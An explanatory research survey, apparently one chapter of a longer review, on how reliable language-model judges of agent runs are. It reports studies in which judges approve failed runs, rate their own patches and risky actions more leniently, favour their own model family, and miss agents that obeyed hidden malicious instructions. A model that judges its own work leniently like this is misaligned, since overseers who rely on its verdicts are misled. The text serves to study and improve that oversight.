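### Why more samples and longer reasoning help little

A common way to make a model more reliable is to ask it several times and take the most frequent answer. Andrade and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sampling eight verdicts for each run. The share of failures caught went from 47% to 48% on VisualWebArena and from 63% to 62% on OSWorld.

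Voting removes random errors, but these were systematic. It reinforces whichever verdict the model gives more often on a run, right or wrong. Suppose a single verdict is right 40% of the time on one failed run and 60% on another. With nine votes, the majority is right about 27% of the time on the first run and 73% on the second, so the average is still 50%. On failed VisualWebArena runs, a sampled verdict was right just 48% of the time, close to the average in this example.

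Longer reasoning helped somewhat. With its thinking mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of the failures on VisualWebArena and 73% on OSWorld, gains of 8 and 10 points over an ordinary step-by-step prompt. Qwen3-235B gained only 2 points across both benchmarks. In the transcripts, the judges often used the extra reasoning to explain why a flawed run was fine, which may explain its limited value. For example, the judge justified the shopping agent's decision to put the first search result in the cart.

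Rewording the scale in 28 ways also helped little. Offering only "success" and "failure" made the bias worse, and Gemini then caught just 36% of the failures on VisualWebArena. A middle option gave the model a label for doubtful runs, though judges rarely chose "uncertain" when the scale included it.

Tied scores limit what statistical correction can do. When Gemini rated runs from 1 to 10, about three quarters of its ratings fell in the top tenth of the scale, so rescaling had few differences in score to use. Platt scaling, fitted on 605 labelled runs, raised the share of failures caught only from 37% to 40%. A method that used more compute worked better. The researchers sampled eight verdicts per run, used the share of "success" verdicts as the score, and chose the threshold using the labelled runs. The judge then caught 68% of the failures, up from 41%, but the share of successes it passed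 fell from 92% to 77%. Both methods also depend on having many reliable labels, and producing those labels is much of the work the judge was meant to replace.

Using a judge from another model family doesn't remove the bias either. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the actor and a judge, so it was judging its own work in a fresh context, and it caught 47% of its failures. Among the other judges, GPT-4.1 Mini caught 31%, Llama 4 Maverick 42%, Qwen3-235B 47%, GPT-4.1 52% and GPT-5 71%. A more capable judge helped, whichever family it came from.

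Most of Gemini's leniency toward its own runs therefore also appears when unrelated models judge them. Like the patch reviews, though, the comparison does not test self-attribution bias.

Andrade and colleagues suspect that training is the common cause. Models learn from human ratings, which can reward agreeable answers over true ones, and they may fail to use what they know when a question presents information in an unhelpful form. The study doesn't test the first idea, but its remedy gives some support to the second.

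### Writing down the criteria first

The remedy, called self-grounded verification, splits the judgment into two calls to the same model. In the first, the model sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually complete such tasks. In the second, it receives that description and the full trajectory, then gives its verdict.

For the cheapest-product task, a sensible description includes comparing prices and completing the checkout. The two-step judge rejected the run because the agent had never compared prices.

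Performance dropped when the researchers asked for the description and the verdict in a single response rather than separately, because the model fitted its description to the run it was judging. For example, a judge that has already seen an agent add an item to a cart tends to describe shopping as adding items to a cart.

The gain was largest for GPT-4.1 Mini, which caught 65% of the failures instead of 40%. GPT-5 improved from 78% to 87%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena, the rates imply that precision rose from about 60% to 72%. The method needs no labels or second model, and it beat a judge prompted with evaluation criteria that people had written for that benchmark.

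Most judges became slightly worse at recognising successes, with Gemini's rate falling from 94% to 88%. Part of this drop arises because the scripts are lenient. They pass some careless purchases that the two-step judge rejects, and counting those rejections as errors understates the judge's accuracy.

The remaining false approvals often come from misperceiving images. In one task, both the agent and the judge miscounted the objects in a picture. A list of criteria can include counting the objects, but it can't ensure that the judge counts them correctly.

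### The cost to an agent that relies on the verdict

To test how these errors affect agents, Andrade and colleagues used the judge's verdicts to help agents improve. In one experiment on VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash served as both actor and judge. The actor attempted a task, received a verdict, wrote a short reflection on what had gone right or wrong, and tried again with access to its reflections.

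With a perfect checker, three rounds of this raised the success rate by up to 21 points, which shows that the agent could fix many of its failures once it knew about them. With the ordinary model judge, the gains were minimal and soon levelled off. That judge missed around half of the failures, and after each miss the agent reflected on why it had supposedly succeeded. The two-step judge raised success by up to 10 points, about half the gain with the perfect checker.

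In a second experiment, whenever the agent declared that it had finished, the judge could send it back with written feedback. On OSWorld the judge checked the run every five steps, because UI-TARS could quickly do damage that was hard to undo, such as deleting a file.

| | VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45% | 22% |
| With ordinary judge | 46% | 24% |
| With two-step judge | 54% | 27% |

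Compared with running the agent alone, adding the ordinary judge increased token use by half and raised the VisualWebArena score by one point. Adding the two-step judge more than doubled token use and raised the score by nine points. A passage in the paper's appendix gives the two-step gains as 5 and 2 points, but the paper's detailed results agree with the larger figures.

In this experiment, the two-step judge wrongly sent the agent back on 7.4% of the VisualWebArena tasks. The agent usually checked its work and still finished successfully, so only 0.8% of all tasks turned from success to failure. Correct rejections turned about 10% of tasks from failure to success, so approving a failed attempt did more harm here than rejecting a successful one.

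False rejections can be harmful. In one task, the user would accept a product from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, and the agent found a suitable one. The judge required the cheapest product across both states, and the agent ran out of steps while trying to compare them. False rejections would also be more harmful where repeating an action does damage, such as placing an order twice.

The researchers tried the same idea on a simulated robot arm in robomimic, a set of manipulation tasks. The arm had to insert an L-shaped piece into a base and hang a tool on it. A judge looked at the scene every 20 time steps and could make the controller plan again. The controller completed 24% of runs alone, 16% with the ordinary judge and 32% with the two-step judge. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so each judge's result differs from the controller's by only four runs, which could easily be chance.

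### Critiques of individual tool calls

In the studies described so far, the judge gives one verdict on a whole run. A judge can also examine each step as it happens, so that a developer can stop a customer-service agent before it refunds the wrong order. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents human assessments of judges' step-by-step critiques.

The agents worked on two benchmarks, τ-bench and DA-Code. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated shop customer and uses tools to look up or change orders under a written store policy. DA-Code consists of data-analysis tasks. At every step, the judge saw what the agent had seen and the agent's latest message or tool call, but nothing that happened afterwards. It then said whether that message or call contained an error and why.

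Three data scientists then reviewed the errors that the judges had flagged, with the whole run in view. They marked each critique as correct, as pointing to a real error but explaining it badly, or as a false alarm. Their agreement on a shared sample was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Adding up the counts for both benchmarks gives the following:

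| Judge | Critiques | Correct | Real error, poor explanation | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

With high reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B was right that there was an error in 84% of the cases it flagged, but it also explained the error correctly in only 58%. (The paper's summary gives 88% and 65% for its strongest judge.) An evaluation that compares only the yes-or-no verdicts would count the full 84% as correct. If the agent acts on the critique, a wrong explanation can lead it to fix the wrong thing.

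Extra reasoning helped much more here than on the web runs. It cut false alarms from 187 to 68 and raised correct critiques from 157 to 250. Careful reading may help more in τ-bench because the judge gets all the evidence as text, namely the store policy, the customer's request and the tool results. The mistakes were also the opposite of agreement bias. The prompt told the judges to report any error, even inefficiency, and the low-effort judge responded by flagging many steps that were fine.

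The annotators did not look for errors that every judge had missed, so the dataset measures precision but not recall. Judges that reviewed the same runs can still be compared. Qwen3 was slightly more precise than GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning, but it produced only 148 correct critiques, while GPT-OSS-120B produced 250. This is the same trade-off between strict and lenient judging, with a "pass" here meaning that the judge left a step unflagged.

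The pairings of judges and agents also allow a rough check of whether judges favour their own model family. GPT-OSS-120B judged Qwen3 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, while Qwen3 judged GPT-OSS-20B and itself. Pisupati and colleagues found no significant tendency for judges to flag their own family's steps less often. The test is weak because the agents made different numbers of errors, so even an unbiased judge would flag some agents more often than others.

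The annotators' labels help a little in checking for favouritism, since they show which flags were false alarms. On τ-bench, 10% of Qwen3's flags against GPT-OSS-20B were false alarms, as were 11% of its flags against itself. For GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning, the figures were 11% against GPT-OSS-20B, a model from its own family, and 24% against Qwen3, which might be favouritism. But with low reasoning they were 41% and 44%. One difference among three comparisons is weak evidence, particularly because the better agent makes fewer real errors, which tends to raise the share of flags against it that are false alarms.

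The researchers also tested whether better critiques help an agent. A judge reviewed each step by a GPT-5 mini agent on τ-bench and could ask for one retry. Adding twenty examples of annotator-approved critiques to the judge's prompt gave a small but statistically significant improvement in the agent's results. Adding examples of bad critiques, or a mix of good and bad ones, did not.

### Filtering desktop runs for training

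A judge with a high false-positive rate can still be useful if the people running it control the tasks. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated training data for agents that combine mouse and keyboard actions with typed commands in 16 desktop applications, such as Blender and LibreOffice. Kimi K2.5 attempted the tasks, and GPT-5.4 scored each run between 0 and 1. The researchers kept the 4,923 runs that scored at least 0.75. On a separate set of 320 tasks, about half of Kimi's runs reached that score.

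They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the accepted runs. Its average score on their own benchmark rose from 0.19 to 0.58, but GPT-5.4 assigned those scores too, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-5.4 scores highly. OSWorld provides better evidence because it uses scripts to judge success. With typed commands available, the model's success rate on OSWorld rose from 25% to 40%. The accepted runs were evidently good enough to learn from, but these results don't show how many of them were actually failures.

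The judge's task was easier here than in the agreement-bias study for several reasons. Before any run counted, a reviewing agent opened the application and checked that the task was possible, clearly worded and not already done. It rewrote or discarded tasks that failed. This removed many of the cases in which a judge's verdict could reasonably differ from a script's because it was unclear what the user wanted.

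Kimi was also a much stronger actor than UI-TARS, which raises the precision of any judge.

The judge's strictness also did little harm, because Kimi attempted each task several times. If the judge wrongly rejected one good run, it might still accept another, and a task with no accepted run dropped out of the training data. An agent working for a customer has neither advantage, because the customer can word the request however they like and the judge has to be right about a single attempt.

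## Whether models judge their own work more leniently

Model judges approve a lot of failed work regardless of its source, as Andrade and colleagues found for every judge they tested on web and desktop tasks. So a model that approves its own failures may be no more lenient with its own work than with other work. To find out whether models do favor their own work, researchers have studied three effects. Self-attribution bias depends on where the work appears in the conversation. Shared errors arise when the judge has the same knowledge gaps as the model that did the work. Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own work, or work from its model family, higher than other judges do. Judging the work in a fresh conversation can remove self-attribution bias, but the judge will still have the same knowledge gaps.

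### The same action in different parts of a conversation

Khullar and colleagues asked ten models to rate actions in three positions: in a user's message in a fresh context, in the model's own previous turn, and in the same response as the rating. They could also insert another model's code into the conversation as if the judge had written it, which let them separate the effect of position from that of real authorship.

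The clearest results come from code, where tests can check whether a patch works. The models wrote patches for issues in SWE-bench, an older and easier benchmark than SWE-bench Pro, and rated how likely each patch was to be correct on a ten-point scale. Ratings made in a fresh context separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same response that produced it. The chance of ranking a random failing patch above a random working one therefore rose from about 1% to 8% in the first case and 11% in the second.

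When the researchers put another model's patches in those positions, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The judge also rated its own patches accurately in a fresh context. Its ratings became worse only when the patches were its own and also appeared as its own turn. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. Rereading their earlier reasoning can't fully explain the bias, because it persisted in reasoning models after the researchers removed that reasoning from the conversation.

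The paper is inconsistent about which model these AUROCs belong to. One passage names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, while a caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code. The figures are therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in a particular model. In a wider comparison, where each model also rated every other model's patches, ratings were again most inflated when a model judged its own.

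Self-attribution raised the ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones. If both had risen equally, the AUROC would have stayed the same, and a developer could have corrected the ratings with a higher threshold. Part of the difference may be because working patches probably had high ratings already and little room to rise, but whatever the cause, bad patches become harder to tell from good ones.

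A developer who tests a judge only on other models' work could easily miss this problem. Suppose the judge gets an AUROC of 0.99 on those models' patches, and the developer decides to accept every patch it scores 7 or more. In use, the judge rates its own patches at the end of the conversation in which it wrote them. It gives the failing ones higher scores than it gave failing patches in the test, and some of them reach the threshold.

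Telling the judge who wrote the code had little effect. The researchers showed models identical insecure patches in a fresh context, with a note that the judge had written them, a note that another model had, or no note. A model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. These were ratings of security risk, and ratings of correctness could behave differently. If they don't, hiding the author's name from a judge would do little against this bias, but moving the work to a new conversation would avoid it.

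In both coding and computer-use tasks, the models also tended to rate risky actions as less risky when the actions appeared as their own. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently help.

The researchers also tested whether any answer already in the conversation influences the judge, even if the judge didn't choose it. They had models rate every option in a multiple-choice question, pick one, and then rate all the options again. Some of the questions had no right answer, so knowledge could not explain the choice. The models tended to raise their ratings of the option they had picked, though the effect was weaker and less consistent than for code.

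The study tested only short exchanges, not agent runs with dozens of turns or long runs in which the system replaces earlier turns with a summary. The bias might be stronger in those runs, because the judge sees a long record of its own decisions, or weaker, because most of that record is tool results.

### Why these patches were easier to judge

An AUROC of 0.99 seems to conflict with Kaddour and colleagues' study, in which models reviewing finished patches from SWE-bench Pro scored between 0.51 and 0.58. The difference probably comes from how the researchers obtained the patches. The conversation format can't explain it, because the reviewers in that study also worked in a fresh context.

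Khullar and colleagues gave the model an issue and the relevant code, and had it write a patch in a single pass, without exploring the repository or revising its work. They chose issues that an older 70-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve, so that mistakes would be common. Kaddour and colleagues used patches from newer agents that had worked through a repository step by step, on changes that typically spanned several files. Such an agent can fix much of what looks wrong before it stops, so the failures that remain tend to look right. A patch written in one pass is more likely to have a flaw that a careful reader can see, such as a missing case or an edit to the wrong function.

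Two other differences may have helped. SWE-bench's issues come from public projects and predate the models, so the models may have seen the real fixes in training. The issues also range from easy to nearly hopeless, so a judge can score well by recognising which ones are hard. Cuadron and Gupta's paired implementations removed that clue.

The drop in AUROC is therefore more informative than its level. On hard patches, a judge's AUROC may already be near 0.5, so it may drop little even if appearing as the author raises the judge's ratings.

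### How much a judge adds to a solver

A fresh context doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake as the model that did the work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) looked for such shared errors in 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models worked on nine sets of questions, including school and competition mathematics, science, general knowledge, logic puzzles and Sudoku. The main comparison used 21 models that had undergone post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Each judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

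The prompt presented every solution as a student's answer, never as the judge's own earlier turn, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the solutions themselves. However, these are question-answering tasks, and the judges never saw an agent's trajectory.

The study's main measure is verifier gain, the judge's precision minus the solver's accuracy. Imagine asking the solver for one answer after another until the judge accepts one. Without the judge, the chance of a right answer is the solver's accuracy, p. With the judge, it is the share of accepted answers that are right, which depends on the judge's true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f:

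precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The top of the fraction is the share of all answers that are right and accepted. The bottom is that share plus the share that are wrong and accepted.

Suppose that the solver is right 60% of the time and that the judge accepts 95% of right answers. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 57 right ones. The gain then depends on how many of the 40 wrong answers it accepts:

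| False-positive rate | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38 | 60% | 0 points |
| 70% | 28 | 67% | 7 points |
| 30% | 12 | 83% | 23 points |

In the top row, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so it adds nothing. Cutting the false-positive rate from 70% to 30% more than triples the gain, with no change to the solver or to the judge's recall.

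Lu and colleagues tested the formula's predictions on 144 pairings of solver and judge, letting the solver try each question up to ten times. The actual improvements followed the predicted ones, more closely with ten attempts than with three. Actual improvements will tend to be somewhat smaller than predicted, because the formula treats all questions alike. If a solver always gets a question wrong, asking again can't produce a right answer for the judge to accept.

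### Why similar models accept each other's mistakes

Models that were better at solving the questions were also more accurate judges overall. But they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Self-checking gave the smallest gains, checking within a family gave slightly larger ones, and checking across families gave the largest. Better solvers gained no more from self-checking than weaker ones did.

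A likely reason is that a model checks an answer with the same knowledge and habits it used to produce the answer. If it has learned a chemical fact incorrectly, it may derive a wrong answer from that fact. When it later checks the answer, it relies on the same error, so the answer seems consistent. A model with different training is less likely to have learned that error.

To test this, the researchers measured how similar the text of solutions was between pairs of models. Across 108 pairings of a solver and a judge from different families, the more similar the two models' text was, the more often the judge accepted wrong answers and the smaller the gains were. A second measure of similarity, based on how predictable the solver's text is to the judge, showed the same pattern. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

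The strength of the models could explain some of this correlation. Strong models resemble each other partly because they give the same correct answers, and their few mistakes tend to be on questions that are hard for most judges.

The comparison of gains has a related problem: a judge adds less to a stronger solver because there are fewer mistakes to remove. The judge from the example, which accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, adds 23 points to a solver that is right 60% of the time, but only about 7 to one that is right 90% of the time. A strong model that checks itself is always checking a strong solver, while its average across families includes many weaker ones. At least for the strongest models, some of the advantage of checking across families therefore comes from weaker solvers having more mistakes to remove. The false-positive rates don't have this flaw and show the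 same pattern, so shared errors remain a plausible part of the explanation.

The study's model families also overlap. Its "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained further on the output of DeepSeek's R1, and it counts the base and post-trained versions of a model as separate families. Some judges from "other" families therefore shared an origin with the solver, which may have made the difference between families look smaller than it is.

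### Training for reasoning, and checks made while solving

Lu and colleagues also compared base Qwen models with versions post-trained for reasoning with GRPO. This training improved solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. When judging their own answers, the trained models accepted more of the wrong ones, and their verifier gain fell even though they also rejected fewer of the right ones. The trained models, especially Qwen3, were better than the base models at judging other families' answers.

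One reading is that training for reasoning biases a model more toward its own way of thinking. Lu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that strong models already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, 73% of the DeepSeek models', and only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

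If this explanation is right, a second check adds little because the model has already corrected the mistakes it can recognise. It accepts most of the rest because it can't detect them, even without favouring its own work. The same model can still be useful to a solver from another family, whose work it has not yet checked.

A count of phrases is weak evidence, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything or finding an error. A better test would stop a model from checking its work while solving and measure whether a later check then helps more. Still, both explanations support using a different model to check a strong reasoning model's answers on this kind of task.

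The advice is less certain for agents. A trajectory contains the environment's responses, such as error messages and screenshots, which can contradict a belief that the actor and the judge share. The comparisons by Andrade and colleagues on web runs and by Kaddour and colleagues on patches don't rule out shared errors, but neither shows that models are especially bad at judging their own work.

### Self-preference in agent benchmarks

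Several agent benchmarks from 2026 had more than one model judge the same runs, so they can be used to measure self-preference. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel et al., 2026) collected 178 requests that users had sent to a commercial platform for scientific work and had nine models attempt each one. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared 25 agents on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong et al., 2026) had agents handle complaints from simulated customers. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tested whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

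| Study | Judge | Extra favour shown | Towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brueckner and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 points on a scale of 0 to 10 | its own runs |
| | Grok 4.5 | 0.11 points | its own runs |
| Bodhwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.75 points on a scale of 1 to 7 | Claude agents |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.67 points | Claude agents |
| Ng and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 standard deviations | its own runs |
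| | Qwen3-32B | 0.19 standard deviations | its own runs |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.15 standard deviations | its own runs |
| | GPT-5 | 0.09 standard deviations | its own runs |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 2.4 percentage points | GPT agents |

Each figure compares a judge with other judges, because a high score for its own model could mean the model did well. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own runs an average of 7.90 and the other eight models 5.06, a gap of 2.84 points. The other two judges gave Sol's runs 8.11 and the other models 6.09, a gap of 2.02. Sol's self-preference is the difference between the two gaps, 0.83 points when calculated from unrounded scores.

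Sol was a stricter judge than the others, but much less so with its own runs. It scored runs by Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5 between 1.2 and 1.8 points lower than the other judges did. It scored its own runs only 0.2 points lower, and those of GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same developer, 0.4 points lower. The judges were not told which model had produced a run, though they may have recognised its style.

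Differences in the judges' standards could also produce this pattern. The three judges together flagged overclaiming in 6% of their assessments of Sol's runs and 10% of those of Luna's, compared with 28% to 33% for Opus, Kimi and Grok. If Sol penalises overclaiming more than the other judges do, it will favour OpenAI's models even without recognising them. Sol may have learned that standard from the same training that made those models more careful. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate a real disagreement about quality from a judge's recognition of its own model family.

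The figures for Claude in *GAUGE* have another weakness. Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and this margin was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for others. That could mean that Opus favours Claude, or that GPT-5.5 is too hard on it. The benchmark has its own check on success, based mainly on whether the agent left the shop's or airline's database in the right state, and this helps to decide between the two:

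| Agent | Place by actual success | Place by Claude Opus 4.8 | Place by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, higher randomness | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4, higher randomness | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Both judges placed the best Claude agents too low and the GPT agents too high. Comparing the judges only with each other would have missed this shared bias toward the GPT agents. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the 0.75 points to self-preference, but the Claude judge was closer to the ground truth, which gives more reason to suspect GPT-5.5's scores.

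All four judges in the complaint study significantly favoured their own model's conversations, but two of them favoured some other models' almost as much. GPT-5 favoured DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly as much as itself (0.07 against 0.09 standard deviations), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro favoured GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly as much as its own model. GPT-5 did not favour its developer's models in general, since it scored GPT-4o mini 0.12 standard deviations lower than the other judges did. Only Llama and Qwen showed a preference that was clearly specific to their own conversations. Llama's preference was the largest of the four, at about a quarter of a point on the study's five-point scale.

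In *INFUSE*, GPT-4o mini's leniency towards GPT agents was a far smaller problem for the benchmark than its failure to notice when agents obeyed malicious instructions. Human annotators found 60 runs in which the agent had done so, and GPT-4o mini missed 24 of them. This 40% miss rate is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the annotated sample included extra runs on which model judges disagreed.

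### Whether the rankings survive

Self-preference mostly leaves the broad order of models intact. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges give the same ranking and 0 when they don't agree at all, was 0.955 in *K-Bench*. It was only 0.767 in the complaint study, but Ng and colleagues calculated it from separate rankings for each scenario, where chance matters more. On average scores, Llama still ranked its own model fifth out of seven, the same place GPT-5 and Qwen gave it. In *INFUSE*, model rankings by judges from three families had correlations of 0.917 to 0.945. The rate at which agents obeyed malicious instructions ranged from 3% to 42%, so a self-preference of 2.4 points could change the ranking little.

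First place is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in *K-Bench* with an average of 8.04, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 7.61. That lead is about half the size of Sol's preference for itself, and both other judges put Opus first. Sol also ranked its sibling Luna second, while the others ranked it fourth. In the complaint study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5 in the main results, but in a comparison of the four judges, all of them ranked GPT-5 first, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself.

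The judges are weakest at comparing agents of similar quality, which developers often need to do. In *GAUGE*, the four judges' rankings of all 25 agents had correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 with actual success. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the worse one first in 0.9% of cases. For closer pairs, the figure was 31%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of these apparent errors may come from uncertainty in the measured success rates, which is 3 to 6 points.

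Averaging the scores of the two Claude and two GPT judges did not reduce the error rate. The average put the worse agent first in 27 of the 87 close pairs, as many as Opus did alone, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. A panel drawn from several developers can reduce the effect of one judge's preference for its own model, but it can't correct a mistake that all of its members make. Declining to rank pairs whose score differences could not be distinguished from noise cut the error rate to about 15% on the remaining pairs. However, it left at least half of the close pairs undecided.

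## How the evidence and the question shape the verdict

Developers can change the evidence they give a judge or the question they ask it without replacing the judge. These two choices help explain why a model that acts badly can still judge well, and why it sometimes repeats the actor's mistakes.

### The same model before and after the fact

Liu and colleagues gave the same six models both roles on ALFWorld. As an actor, the decision model JEV completed 42.9% of the tasks, and most of its failures involved doing steps in the right order. It completed 70.8% of tasks with two parts that can come in either order, such as putting two pencils in a drawer, but only 14.7% of tasks that required cleaning, heating or cooling an object before placing it. The heated mug is one of these tasks, and the model is diverted by the easier subgoal of putting the mug down.

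Reminding the models to consider dependencies hardly helped. When an agent was about to place an unheated or uncleaned object, the reminder changed success rates by −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. A worked example about a heated mug helped some models more, but JEV's success rate rose only from 19.0% to 24.1%.

The models judged individual actions in recorded runs, scoring each from 0 to 1 without access to any success label. The researchers gave the judge either the run up to the action being scored or the whole run, and asked either how likely the task was to succeed after the action or whether the action had contributed usefully to the goal.

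In one of the runs, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. JEV gave these scores when asked whether each action had helped:

| Action | Seeing only the run so far | Seeing the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Take it out again | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
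| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Put the heated mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Without the rest of the run, JEV made the same mistake as a judge that it makes as an actor. It approved of putting the cold mug away and gave low scores to the steps toward heating it. Adding the later steps showed what those actions were for and raised their scores, but JEV still rated putting the cold mug away above going to the microwave.

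This is a problem for developers who want a judge to check each action before the agent takes it. The judge can't see what happens after the action, so it is likely to approve the same shortcuts that mislead the actor.

Seeing the whole run can also make the judge less informative, because the run usually reveals whether the agent succeeded. A judge that has to estimate the chance of success can then give nearly the same answer for every action. Liu and colleagues compared the two questions on 462 complete runs, and JEV's average scores were:

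| Type of action | "Will the task succeed?" | "Did this action help?" |
|---|---|---|
| Completes a subgoal | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Changes nothing | 0.58 | 0.30 |

When asked whether an action had helped, the models scored actions that completed a subgoal 0.36 higher than useless actions in the same run. The gap was only 0.05 when they were asked about success. All six models separated the two kinds of action better when asked about helping.

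Their judgments were still far from reliable. For a run with four actions that completed a subgoal, the researchers counted how many of those actions were missing from the judge's four highest-scored actions. Another decision model, Decider v1.2, missed 36.5% of them on average.

### Using a poor actor to teach another model

Liu and colleagues then used JEV as a critic, which they call a "teacher", for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. They trained the small model with GRPO, which normally gives every action in a run the same credit. JEV's scores adjusted that credit:

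advantage of an action = GRPO advantage + 0.5 × (its score − average score in the group)

An action that JEV rated above average therefore became more probable than its run's outcome alone would have made it. The small model's success rates after training were:

| What JEV saw and was asked | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No scores from JEV | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Run so far, "will it succeed?" | 79.0% | 67.7% |
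| Run so far, "did it help?" | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole run, "will it succeed?" | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole run, "did it help?" | 82.9% | 71.4% |

On ALFWorld, the best combination raised success by 10 points. Asking about success instead, with the same complete runs as evidence, made the small model perform slightly worse than it did with no critic, probably because scores for success mostly repeat the outcome reward and add JEV's errors. That explanation is incomplete, since the same question still helped on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

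The experiment trained a separate model while JEV's weights stayed fixed, and the environment still supplied the true outcome as part of the reward. This wasn't self-training, so it provides no evidence that JEV could improve its own acting this way, or that its scores would remain useful if it could raise its own reward by changing those scores.

Comparing JEV's 42.9% as an actor with the 82.9% of the small model it taught also exaggerates the value of the teaching, because the small model reached 72.8% from outcome rewards alone. Liu and colleagues took that baseline from an earlier paper rather than rerunning it. The 13.6-point difference between the two questions about complete runs is a cleaner comparison, but the repeated measurements varied the random seed only for testing, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

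The gains on ordered tasks are the best evidence that a poor actor can be a useful critic. JEV completed 14.7% of these tasks as an actor, while the small model trained with JEV's scores completed 86.8%. Scoring a whole training run with JEV cost between $22 and $30.

### The Universal Verifier

A complete web run may contain dozens of screenshots, and the decisive detail may appear in only one of them. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge built at Microsoft for such runs. It splits the judgment into separate model calls, so that no single call has to both define success and search the whole run for evidence of it.

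One of their examples is a request to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The process works as follows:

1. A model writes the criteria from the request alone, before seeing the run. Here the agent has to identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the point of committing to it.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion. The verifier keeps the most relevant few for each one, so a page from early in the run can still count as evidence.
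3. The verifier scores the criteria twice, once from the text record of the agent's actions and once with the screenshots. Where the agent's claims and the screenshots conflict, the screenshots take precedence. In this run, the agent lost a point for recording the brand "Cardon" as "Caron".
4. A separate check looks for things the user did not ask for. In another run, the user wanted to compare shipping costs for a car part, and the agent put the part in the cart.
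5. The verifier gives a process score and a separate yes-or-no verdict on the outcome.

The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned. The outcome verdict depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. JEV's two questions differ in a similar way, although the process score covers whole criteria rather than single actions.

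In self-grounded verification, the model writes its criteria before it sees the run, which keeps it from fitting them to the run. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a simpler precaution against such confirmation bias, in which the judge has to consider side effects, repetition and efficiency before it answers whether the task succeeded.

Criteria can also be too demanding. When asked to judge a request for a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, an early version of the verifier required ticket information and web links that the user had not asked for, so it marked a good run as a failure. Another common error was to penalise one mistake several times. One agent, asked for the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest last name, chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick. The improved verifier penalises the wrong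 choice but still gives credit for correctly looking up Timberlake's net worth. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better criteria accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement with people.

All this takes many model calls. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed 65.

### How much the newer model contributes

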